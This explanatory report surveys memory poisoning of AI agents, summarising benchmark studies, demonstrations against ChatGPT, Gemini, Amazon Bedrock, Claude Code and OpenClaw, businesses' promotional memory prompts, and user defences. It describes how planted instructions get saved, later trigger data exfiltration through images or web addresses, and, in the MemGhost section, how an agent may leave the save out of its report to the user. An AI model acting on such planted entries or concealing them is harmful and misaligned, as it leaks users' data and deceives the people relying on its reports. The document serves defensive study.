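When a model doesn't act on a false entry, the user seldom finds out. In 200 action tests per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused 49 times and the other models between 1 and 12 times. When they didn't refuse, the models mostly completed the task and ignored the entry. It therefore stayed in the store, where it might still influence a later request that was more relevant to it.

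### End-to-end rates in the sleeper study

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same entries through all three stages for all six models except DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the manager model chose what to load, the attack succeeded on related requests in 41.0% to 73.9% of attempts for behaviour goals and 3.0% to 66.0% for action goals. On unrelated requests, it succeeded in 0% to 1.0% of attempts for behaviour goals and 0% to 5.0% for action goals.

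The 3.0% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the related half of the test, it saved three of 100 action entries, the manager recalled all three, and the model acted on all three. Three cases are far too few to estimate a use rate, but they show that the low end-to-end figure came from the write stage and that no later stage stopped the saved entries.

On related requests, loading every entry gave end-to-end rates close to those with the manager (41% to 80% for behaviour goals and 3% to 68% for action goals), because the manager already loaded nearly all the related entries. On unrelated requests, loading every entry raised the highest rate for action goals from 5% to 11%.

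The paper's estimate of up to 27.5% for similarity search on unrelated action requests is probably too high. It combines the recall rate of similarity search with the use rate of entries the manager had selected. The manager selects entries that seem relevant, which a model is more likely to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the 27.5% estimate, had a rate of 7% when all entries were in the context window, and similarity search should not produce a higher rate.

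### Automatic loading in Hermes and search in OpenClaw

In MPBench, Dash and colleagues tested whether saved false entries affected later sessions in two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. After each successful write, they opened a new session with a request from the same domain as the false entry and checked whether the agent's response reflected that entry. The later-effect rate averaged 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes.

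The end-to-end rate is the write rate multiplied by this rate. For conditional commands, it is 0.6789 × 0.1379, or about 9%, on OpenClaw and 0.7600 × 0.9276, or about 70%, on Hermes. The write rates differ by only eight percentage points, so nearly all of the gap arises after the entry is stored.

| Attack class | OpenClaw later effect | OpenClaw end to end | Hermes later effect | Hermes end to end |
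|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | 44.23% | 8.1% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command insertion | 13.79% | 9.4% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | 11.31% | 5.1% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | 5.93% | 0.5% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent insertion | 11.72% | 3.7% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | not applicable | not applicable | 61.67% | 36.0% |

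The end-to-end rate averages about 5% on OpenClaw and 44% on Hermes across the five attack classes that both agents faced. Hermes saved twice as many of the poisoned entries as OpenClaw, and its saved entries took effect nearly four times as often.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in later effect to recall, which was automatic in Hermes but required the model to search in OpenClaw. This explanation is plausible because both agents ran on the same model. If Hermes always loads a saved entry, its later-effect rate is also the rate at which the model uses loaded entries. If the model would have used recalled entries equally often in OpenClaw, then OpenClaw recalled roughly a quarter of its saved entries (its 17.4% later-effect rate divided by Hermes's 65.3% average on the same five classes). The estimate is loose because the agents saved different entries and had different prompts,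 and nobody ran one agent with both recall methods.

Hermes also acted less often on entries that read like ordinary information (35% to 62%) than on those planted by commands or through compaction (70% to 93%). Since recall was automatic for the memory files, most of this difference must come from how the model treated the entries. A stored directive may be harder for the model to ignore than a stored fact.

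OpenClaw's 17.40% rate does not necessarily apply to OpenClaw in general. Pulipaka and colleagues describe OpenClaw as loading all its memories, which conflicts with the account by Dash and colleagues. A later version combines automatic loading with search, so the two teams may have been describing different versions or different files. Zhang and colleagues' MemGhost results are also much higher, with at least 91% of saved entries changing a later session in background runs of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. That study used a different model and only false memories already known to influence OpenClaw, but the contrast shows how much this rate depends on the set-up.

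### Entries that do harm together or only in certain situations

The attacks so far each need one entry that serves the attacker by itself. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark that also covers less direct designs. It shares its name with the attack by Wang, Yang and colleagues but is a separate piece of work. It has three levels:

- A single entry is openly harmful, such as a false notice that a company's software service has moved to an address the attacker owns.
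- Several entries look harmless separately but combine into a harmful conclusion. One might mention that two servers exist, another that the newer one is faster, and another might give the newer one's address.
- A dormant entry has no visible effect until a certain situation arises. An instruction to copy the month-end report to an outside address does nothing for the rest of the month.

The benchmark contains 1,227 human-checked cases. Each case runs twice, once with the attacker's material and once without, and both runs end with the same request. The corruption rate is the share of poisoned runs in which the response matches the attacker's target. Gao and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with three memory-store designs and no defence.

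The average corruption rate was 62.55%. By level, it was 45.37% for single entries, 51.73% for combined entries and 76.72% for dormant entries. Without the attack, the models responded correctly 94.40% of the time, so general unreliability cannot explain the results. Newer models did not do better. GPT-5 had the highest corruption rate of the ten models, at 66.87%, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 54.67%.

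Combined entries work only if the software recalls all the necessary ones for the same request. If a system recalled each of three entries 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would load all three only 51% of the time. In Gao and colleagues' tests with checks on writing in place, 38.59% of the combined attacks got their entries into the store, but the system did not recall them all. When it did, the entries caused the harmful response in 83.6% of cases.

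To confirm that the entries were responsible, the researchers removed them from the loaded set and ran the request again. The response changed from the attacker's version to the correct one in 95.7% of cases for single entries, 88.9% for combined entries and 92.2% for dormant ones. They also measured how far two entries depend on each other:

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

Δ₁ is the change in the response when the first entry is missing, Δ₂ the change when the second is missing, and Δ₁₂ the change when both are. Suppose the attack needs both entries and its failure counts as a change of 1. Removing either entry then gives 1, as does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries acted independently, their effects would add up and Ω would be 0. The average Ω for combined entries was 0.176, so there was some dependence, though far less than in this idealised example.

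Dormant entries had an average influence on the response of 0.414 in the situation the attacker had chosen and about 0.17 in ordinary situations, a difference of 0.242. "Dormant" may therefore overstate how inactive these entries are.

Corruption also depended on the design of the store. It was highest in stores that kept text in intact chunks, lower in those that summarised it into notes, and lowest in those that split it into separate facts, because rewriting dilutes the attacker's material. Checks made when an entry is stored work less well on combined and dormant entries, whose harm appears only at recall, than on openly harmful ones.

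### Competition from genuine records

Many laboratory tests start with an empty store or with few genuine entries on the attacker's topic. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this affects MINJA, an attack that poisons memory through ordinary queries. The paper reports that MINJA's creators achieved a write rate above 95% and made the agent answer wrongly in more than 70% of attempts on most datasets.

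Their own test used an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all staff. The attacker tries to make the agent return another person's data when someone asks about a certain patient. The team wrote 50 versions of the attack and ran them first with an empty memory, then with a memory holding six genuine records, of which four were general medical queries and two concerned the targeted patient.

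With an empty memory, the agent returned the wrong patient's data in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six genuine records in memory, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The agent loaded only three records per request, and genuine records about the patient tended to displace the attacker's.

The protection weakened when the agent loaded more records. With ten per request, the success rates rose to 38% and 27.27%. The attacker had also increased the number of malicious queries from two to four, but this made no significant difference when the agent still loaded three records. If each trial started with six genuine records and added four malicious ones, loading ten meant loading the entire store, so the genuine records could no longer keep the malicious ones out. The genuine records still seem to have had some effect, because both rates remained below those with an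 empty memory, perhaps because the model received correct examples alongside the false ones.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it covered only one pair of patients and two small models. Some of the percentages, such as 6.67%, cannot be shares of exactly 50, which suggests that not all 50 versions counted in every test. The agent compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This favoured short genuine queries that mentioned only the targeted patient's number over malicious ones that contained a second number and an explanation. A search based on meaning might have ranked them differently.

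The sleeper study shows that a larger store doesn't protect the user by itself. False entries competed with about 40 to 60 others, and similarity search still loaded at least 90% of them on related requests. Protection probably depends more on whether the genuine entries cover the same topic. If the agent has handled a topic many times, a false entry has to compete with correct records, so success rates measured with an empty store are probably too high. Those rates may be more accurate for a topic on which the agent has stored nothing, such as a new supplier's bank details.

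### How reuse can strengthen a poisoned procedure

Recall can also change the store. Agents that learn from experience save the outcome of a task, so acting on a false entry may produce more entries like it.

In Hermes, a harmful step in a skill can survive revision as long as it runs without an error. Dash and colleagues add that a skill with a broad description loads for every task that seems to match it, not only for the kind of task that produced it, so a harmful step in it has more chances to run. The 61.67% later-effect rate for poisoned skills comes from a single follow-up session, so it does not measure whether the skills became more harmful with use.

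*MemoryGraft*, a 2025 paper by Srivastava and He, describes the equivalent problem in records of past tasks, an attack they call "poisoned experience retrieval". An agent that finds a record of an apparently successful task tends to repeat the method. If it then saves its own run as another success, the store contains two records of the attacker's method, the second of which the agent really did produce. In an invented example, a store has nine genuine records of a type of task and one false one. If the agent follows the false record three times and saves each run, the share of records containing the harmful step rises from 10% (one of 10) to 31% (four of 13). Deleting the original false record would leave the other three in place.

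Legitimate use can counteract this effect, because every task the agent completes by a sound method adds a correct record that competes with the false ones, as the patient records did in the hospital test. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the agent recalls the false record and whether it counts a task as successful merely because no error occurred.

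## Memory poisoning in products people use

Most of the attacks described so far ran on agents that researchers had built or configured for the purpose. Evidence about products in everyday use comes in three grades. In a demonstration, a researcher poisons an account they control, showing that the attack worked on that product on that date. In an attempt in the wild, somebody tries the technique on real users. Confirmed harm means that investigators have traced an entry in a real user's memory to outside content, and that the entry later caused a loss or changed a decision.

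### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a complete attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. When the user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains the attacker's instructions, ChatGPT saves an instruction to its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction causes ChatGPT to add an invisible image to its replies. To display the image, the app requests it from the attacker's server, using a web address that contains the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers. The server therefore receives a running copy of every new conversation.

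Rehberger had reported the image route to OpenAI in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display. Each app had to apply the check itself, and the Mac and Android apps released in 2024 did not. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security problem. He sent the data-theft demonstration in June, and OpenAI released a fix for the Mac app in September.

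The fix stopped attackers from getting data out through images, but Rehberger notes that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories. An attacker could therefore still plant misinformation, or an instruction that would work again if someone found another way to get data out. The security company Radware later found one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a shared file whose instructions ChatGPT writes into its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers any query. In the demonstration, that task was to leak sensitive data.

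Rehberger's demonstration on Gemini, published in early 2025, had to get past Google's existing protection. Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how he made the memory save depend on the user's next message. He uploaded a document and asked for a summary, which ended with a question. When he answered "yes", Gemini treated the save as something he had requested. Dash and colleagues later included this conditional command in MPBench.

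Gemini saved a false nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. When Rehberger asked how old he was, it gave the false age. The demonstration planted only false facts, and it was easier to spot than the ChatGPT attack because Gemini displays a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it uses the memory tool. Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low but left open the possibility that the product team would fix it. Rehberger's post does not mention a fix.

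Google had responded to an earlier attack of his in much the same way as OpenAI. According to the technology news site Techzine, it restricted Gemini's ability to display links, which closed the known route for stealing data, but took no further steps against the underlying injection technique. Such fixes limit what a poisoned entry can do, but attackers can still write to memory. Nassi, Cohen and Yair have since demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants, delivered through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Permanent memory poisoning is one of their five classes of threat.

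### Agents that businesses and developers run

Companies use Amazon Bedrock Agents to build their own agents. If memory is switched on, a model summarises each session when it ends. The service keeps these summaries for up to 365 days and adds them to the system instructions of later sessions. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in 2025 by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on the summarising step.

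Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. In the attack, the user gives the assistant a link from the attacker. The linked page contains text that imitates the markers around the conversation in the summarising model's prompt, so that model treats part of the page as its own instructions. The live conversation looks normal because the text is aimed at the summarising model and is unrelated to the user's request. When the session ends, the attacker's instructions are included in the summary, which is saved to memory. When the user returns several days later to book another trip, the assistant books it correctly but also sends the details to the attacker's server, by putting them in a web address and opening it with its ordinary web-reading tool.

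Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, so the attack reached only the person who had opened the link. It also left off Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filter for prompt attacks, and describes the set-up as minimally protected. Amazon responded that customers can easily prevent the problem by enabling Guardrails and an existing step that screens the user's input. Unit 42 agrees that these would mitigate this particular attack, but doesn't report a test with them on. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen to a deployer who leaves them off, but doesn't measure how well they work.

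Cisco researchers found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an attack they call MemoryTrap. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler explains that the attack reached persistent memory and other files that the agent trusts as instructions. The vulnerability has since been fixed. Habler warns that a single poisoned entry can spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent delegates work to. Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL have observed spread between agents in the laboratory. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that a one-paragraph warning cut this spread to near zero.

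Self-hosted agents, which run on the user's own machine, are also vulnerable because they can refuse a malicious instruction and still save it to memory. In August 2026 IronCore Labs attacked OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, which recognised and blocked the direct attempts. But OpenClaw also keeps a daily memory file of what has happened, and its notes on the blocked attacks sometimes included a summary or an exact copy of the attacker's instruction. A later session could then read that instruction as part of the agent's own notes. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026), a short summary of the work, gives no success rate.

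### Tests on live websites

These demonstrations each show one attack working, usually after the researcher has adjusted it until it does. The website tests by Pulipaka and colleagues covered 25 cases for each product, and the results varied with the product and the type of goal:

| Product | Behaviour goals saved | Action goals saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 12 of 13 | 12 of 12 | 24 of 25 |
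| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 19 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 13 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 25 |

The team chose only attacks that had already succeeded against the same model in the laboratory, to check whether the team's imitation of each product was accurate. If the imitation was accurate, nearly all of these attacks should have worked again. Nearly all of them did for ChatGPT and Claude, which makes the laboratory results for those two models more credible.

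Gemini's lower total is harder to interpret because some of the failures may reflect an unreliable memory feature more than resistance to the attack. In several runs it replied that it could not form memories although the feature was on, and in others it replied that it had saved an entry that did not appear in the list of saved memories. The website tests also checked only whether an entry was saved. The team measured recall and use only in its own simulated set-ups.

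### Microsoft's count of promotional links

The best-documented real-world attempts come from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding hidden instructions to "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a prefilled message, which asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

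The instruction therefore reaches the assistant as the user's own message. Most of the attacks above depend on the model mistaking outside content for the user's words, but here the software presents the text as coming from the user. Even a model that perfectly distinguished outside content from user messages could still save the entry.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies was a security vendor. Most of Microsoft's published examples tell the assistant to treat a site as an authority, and the most aggressive prompts inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a ready-made package called CiteMET, whose promoters describe such tools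 as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The count shows that dozens of real companies tried to write to the memories of AI assistants without their users' consent. It probably understates the number of companies, because it covers only links that appeared in email, and the buttons are on web pages. It may also miss subtler wording. Every prompt Microsoft found contained an expression such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but if its researchers searched for such words, as the queries it offers to customers do, they would have missed prompts without them.

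The number of people affected is unknown. Fifty distinct prompts could have appeared in fifty emails or in millions, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or, more importantly, how many assistants saved an entry and how many later recommendations changed. The saved entry it showed in an assistant's memory list was for a website it had made up as an illustration. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is also hypothetical. Microsoft adds that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot.

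Some of these entries would probably have affected later conversations if an assistant had saved them. In the sleeper study, planted entries that promoted a product or brand influenced 41.5% of later conversations on average across six models, even though half of the test conversations were on unrelated topics. The study put the entries directly into memory, so it doesn't show how many of these entries assistants saved, which is missing from Microsoft's data.

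### Attacks on memory files and memory software

Criminals have also attacked the files and software that make up an agent's memory. In the reported cases, they stole data or delivered malware, but they are not known to have altered an agent's stored memories.

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock detected malware that had copied a victim's OpenClaw files, including a token for connecting to the agent and the file that sets out its principles and behaviour. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent Configuration Files and Gateway Tokens* (2026) reports that the malware had no component designed for OpenClaw and picked up the files in a broad search for sensitive data. The reported attack was theft rather than memory poisoning. If the agent's port was exposed, the attacker could have used the token to connect and perhaps change the agent's memory, though nobody has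 reported that this happened.

The same month, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, a site where OpenClaw users share skills. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, one account had uploaded more than 300. Many of the skills looked clean but instructed the agent to download and run malware. This is closer to memory poisoning, except that the user deliberately installs the skill instead of the agent saving it on its own. The figures count uploaded skills and don't show how many users were harmed.

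In September 2026, attackers compromised two packages from MemTensor, one of which is a memory plugin for OpenClaw, and added a program that steals passwords and access keys. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the plugin's malicious code could start when the agent recalled a memory. That code could presumably have planted false memories too, but the report describes only the theft of credentials. The attackers were apparently more interested in using the memory system to steal passwords than to influence the agent.

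### How common attacks are

News coverage up to early November 2026 appears to include no confirmed victim of memory poisoning, on either commercial assistants or self-hosted agents. A case may have escaped notice, but some reports that sound like real attacks describe demonstrations. For example, OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes a test in which the researcher Rehberger poisoned the memory of his own Gemini account. Counting such entries as attacks would therefore overstate the number of real cases.

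IT Pro's November article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* is consistent with this. In it, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using the technique broadly and that most examples come from security researchers. He gives no figures, but his assessment is somewhat more persuasive because companies that sell security services have more reason to exaggerate a threat than to play it down.

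The absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most kinds of attack. Kasabji points out that there may be no malware, stolen password or compromised account for security software to find, and that a false entry may take effect weeks after it was planted. By then the victim may see only a bad recommendation or a payment to the wrong account. To confirm the cause, an investigator would need to find the entry and trace its source, but many memory systems have kept no record of it.

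Kasabji's view and Microsoft's count are compatible because they concern different people. Businesses were already using the technique for promotion in early 2026, though nobody has measured well how widely. Criminal use looks rare, though some of it may be going undetected. A likely reason is that criminals who target agents can still profit from stealing credentials directly. Technical difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it, since a website owner can install a free package and a single email has worked against several current models in tests. Criminal use could become more common as more agents gain authority to make payments and their owners protect stored credentials better.

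## What users can do, and why it does not stop a determined attacker

A user can read and delete what an agent has stored, switch its memory off, open untrusted material in chats that cannot write to memory, and restrict the agent's tools. These measures lower exposure and limit damage but leave gaps a determined attacker can use. Turning memory off prevents new entries only if the product fully applies the setting, and the user loses the feature.

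The measures act at different stages of an attack. A temporary chat should prevent the agent from saving anything to memory from content the user opens in it. Deletion prevents the agent from recalling a false claim if it removes every copy of the claim. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't stop it from saving or recalling a false entry, but it reduces the harm the agent can do by acting on it.

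### Reading what the product has stored

The most direct check is to open the memory settings and read the entries, though how much this reveals depends on the product. Claude saves memory as separate topics and lists all of them in its settings, where the user can read, edit or delete each one, according to the late November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The list does not cover past chats, which Claude can search separately on paid plans.

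ChatGPT can give users a less complete view of its memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, describes an older form of memory that keeps an explicit list and a newer one that continually updates a broader summary. The summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A false claim could therefore influence answers without appearing in the summary. Users whose accounts offer both forms can switch back to the explicit list, which is easier to check but doesn't show what ChatGPT has gathered from past chats.

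Some products also show which memories they used for an answer. ChatGPT may display "Sources" below a reply, with links to the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed. Gemini usually adds a "Your saved info" label when it has used something the user asked it to save. Both can help a user trace a strange answer to a false entry, but OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

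In principle, a file-based agent is easier to inspect. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files that anyone with access to the machine can open. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the chat window doesn't show these files, so the user has to find them in the server's file system. They include a long-term memory file, dated daily notes, and separate files for the user's profile, the agent's identity and its rules of behaviour.

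The user should check all of these files, because attackers can usefully target others besides the long-term memory file. MemGhost is an attack that plants a false memory with a single email. When Zhang and colleagues trained it, they gave full reward for an entry in a file that loads in every session, but only a fifth of that for an entry in storage that the agent has to search. The attacker model therefore learned to favour core files, such as the one that holds the agent's instructions.

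Reading several long files for one false line is slow, but a user who keeps dated backups can have software list the lines that changed since the last check. Zhang and colleagues detected writes on their practice agent in much the same way, by comparing its files before and after each run. If the agent stores its memory in a database, the user may need special queries or tools to make the same comparison.

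### What deletion leaves behind

A false claim can exist in the original document, the chat in which the agent read it, the saved entry, and any summary the software has built from these, so deleting one copy often leaves the others.

| Product | What the user removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A saved memory | The chat it came from, and copies in the summary, uploaded files or connected apps |
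| ChatGPT | A chat | A separate saved memory made from that chat |
| ChatGPT | Everything in the memory summary | Past chats |
| Claude | A chat | Memory entries made from that chat |
| Claude | All memory, with the reset option | Past chats, which Claude may still be able to search |
| Gemini | A chat | The same information in a connected app such as Gmail |
| Gemini | The connection to an app | The same information in a past chat |
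| OpenClaw | A line in the long-term memory file | The daily note that recorded the claim |

OpenAI advises users who want to fully remove a saved memory from ChatGPT to delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information. They also have to remove the information from the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. These changes can take time to spread through the system. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but it does not use deleted memories to personalise later answers.

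ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which is a poor choice for an entry the user suspects is false. It makes ChatGPT mention the information less often but leaves the source in place, so the user may just see fewer signs of the problem.

Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature draws on a user's other Google services. To remove something Gemini has remembered from a connected app, Google's March 2026 instructions are to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If the user instead deletes the original email or photo, Gemini's answers may take days to change. Deleting a chat from Gemini's recent list also removes the activity record and any documents the user created in that chat, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. This is more than deleting a chat does in ChatGPT or Claude.

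With OpenClaw, a deleted entry might come back. If the false claim survives in a daily note, the scheduled "dreaming" process could promote it to long-term memory again. The false entry may also still be in the context window of an open conversation, so the user should end the session after deleting it.

The agent may also have saved other entries because it acted on the false one. Searching the whole store for the same address, account, company or procedure is therefore safer than deleting only the entry the user found.

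A user who can't tell which entry is false can clear them all. Claude's reset option permanently deletes all memories, including those attached to projects. This removes the current false entries, but it may make the next attack easier because it also deletes genuine entries, which can be recalled instead of false ones, as they were in the hospital-records test. Restoring the old memories from an export would also bring back the false ones unless the user checks each memory first.

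### Turning memory off

Claude lets users pause memory as well as reset it. During a pause, Claude keeps its existing entries but does not use them or add to them. Anthropic states that conversations held during the pause will not enter memory when the user turns it back on. A user who has to work with untrusted documents for a week can therefore pause memory for that time without losing the genuine entries.

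ChatGPT's switch gives less protection. OpenAI warns that when a user turns Memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history, and the warning does not exclude chats held while Memory was off. Turning Memory off may therefore only delay a false entry, so the user should delete any chat that contained the suspicious document before turning Memory back on.

Some ChatGPT accounts have separate switches for "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". Turning off the first also turns off the second, but turning off only the second leaves saved memories active.

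Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting controls whether Google stores a user's chats in their account. According to Google's July 2026 instructions, Google still stores conversations for up to 72 hours when the setting is off. Turning the setting off also disconnects Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos and other services. Gemini can then no longer read a hostile email through its Gmail connection, which reduces exposure, but it also loses much of what makes it useful as an agent.

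An organisation's memory switch can work differently from a user's. According to Anthropic's help page in late August 2026, turning off Claude's memory for an organisation immediately deleted all its members' entries. By late November, turning it off kept the entries but stopped Claude from using them. Members could no longer view or delete them, and Claude could use them again if an owner turned memory back on. An administrator who responded to an attack by turning memory off would therefore only suspend the false entries. The switch also doesn't cover Claude products with separate memory, such as Claude Tag and Claude Science, and some projects keep using their own memory.

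### Temporary chats and separate sessions

A temporary chat is less disruptive because the user gives up memory for only one conversation, but options with similar names work differently.

| Option | Does it use existing memories? | Can it affect later chats? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | The user chooses before it starts | Only if the user saves the chat |
| Claude incognito chat | No | No |
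| Claude chat with memory turned off | No | Yes, if a later chat searches for it |
| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off | No | Yes, because Gemini can use it to personalise other chats |

The safest of these modes for a suspicious document are Claude's incognito chat and ChatGPT's temporary chat in its "Unpersonalized" setting, which uses no existing memories, custom instructions or plugins. A temporary chat that does use existing memories can't add a false entry, but it puts those memories in the same context window as the attacker's text, so the attacker could steal them if the agent can also send data out. If the user later saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat, and ChatGPT may draw on it for memory.

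Turning off memory for a single Claude chat stops Claude from saving anything from that chat to memory, but the chat stays in the history, where later conversations can find it. Anthropic excludes incognito chats from both memory and later searches. Similarly, turning off Personal Intelligence for one Gemini chat stops Gemini from using past information, but the chat can still influence later ones. To prevent this, the user needs the Temporary Chat mode described in Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

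Opening an ordinary new chat for untrusted material gives no protection, because all ordinary chats share the same memory. A separate project does not always isolate its contents either. In August 2026, each Claude project had its own memory, separate from chats outside it. By November, chats outside projects could also use a project's memory, unless the user turned off "Use account memory" for that project. A user who set up a project for untrusted documents in August might therefore have lost the separation without changing anything. For OpenClaw, the equivalent would be a second installation with its own files and no access to the first.

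A user can carry a false claim out of even a properly isolated session. If they summarise a document in a temporary chat and paste the summary into an ordinary one, any false statement in the summary arrives as part of the user's own message. The main agent then has less reason to distrust the statement than if it had read it in the original document.

### Links, documents and email

Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a message already filled in. A user can avoid this route by opening the assistant separately and typing the request. If a link has already filled in a message, the user should delete it, or read all of it before sending if the product allows. The page may still contain hidden instructions, but these will at least reach the assistant as outside content rather than as the user's words.

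Caution about links and attachments doesn't help with an agent that reads the user's inbox. Anyone who knows the address can send an email, and the agent may open it before the user sees it. The user can stop automatic inbox checks or limit them to certain senders, if the agent allows it, but then the agent does less of the work the user wanted.

Ordinary email protection helps only in part. Standard authentication checks whether a message comes from the domain it claims, not whether its content belongs in memory. An attacker's message can pass if it comes from the attacker's own domain or a hijacked account. Zhang and colleagues started their tests with the email already in the inbox, so their success rates don't account for messages that a spam filter would have blocked.

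### Limiting tools and connected accounts

If an agent can't send email or make payments, a false memory entry can't make it forward invoices or pay the wrong account. A user who needs only summaries can give the agent read-only access to the inbox. For payments, the agent can prepare the transfer, and the user can approve it in the bank's own app after checking the account details against an independent record.

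A user can easily miss some of the tools that send data out. Removing permission to send email would not have stopped Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, which leaked data through the web-reading tool. When an agent handles confidential material, the user has to consider every tool that can contact an outside server.

Disconnecting an app also doesn't undo earlier exposure, because OpenAI notes that any content already drawn from the app stays in past conversations. Limiting the agent's tools does little against false facts in memory, such as an invented illness, because the agent can give bad advice without using any tool.

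By default, Claude also doesn't save entries on sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. If the user turns on the setting that allows them, Claude displays a notice each time it saves one. Leaving the setting off should block some of the false entries used in the studies, such as invented illnesses and political beliefs. Anthropic gives no figure for how reliably the restriction works when an attacker tries to get around it.

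### A routine after a suspicious link or document

1. Stop the conversation, and don't answer a question at the end of the agent's reply. In the attack on Gemini, the user's "yes" triggered the save.
2. Pause scheduled tasks, and disconnect tools that can send data, make payments or change files. This limits the damage while the user investigates.
3. Open the memory settings or files directly. Look for recent changes, including in the agent's instruction files and daily notes.
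4. Copy any suspicious entry and note the time before deleting it. In a workplace, report it first, because the investigators may have no other record. Claude's audit log for organisations, for example, doesn't record a member's edits to memory.
5. Delete the entry, the chat and any uploaded copy of the document. For an email, remove the message or disconnect the mailbox. In Gemini, the user can also delete all activity from the last hour or day.
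6. Start a new conversation before using the agent again. Verify any account number, address or instruction that it may have taken from memory.
7. Check the store again after a few days, because summaries and connected apps may update late.

If the agent has already acted on the entry, the user also has to deal with the results, such as a payment or a changed file, because deleting the entry doesn't reverse them.

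### Asking the agent what it did

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a user could expose MemGhost by asking the agent to account for its work. They added a sentence to the request to check the inbox, telling the agent to report what it checked and what actions it took. To keep the save hidden, as the attacker intended, the agent would now have to omit it from that report.

| Agent and model | Saved, ordinary request | Saved, user asks | Later effect, user asks | End to end, ordinary request | End to end, user asks |
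|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 67.9% | 48.2% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 78.6% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 87.5% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, end-to-end attack success fell from 42 of the 56 cases to one. Most of the drop came from disclosure, which this study counts as a failed attack. The agent still saved the false entry in 38 cases, and in 27 cases the false memory changed its behaviour in the later session.

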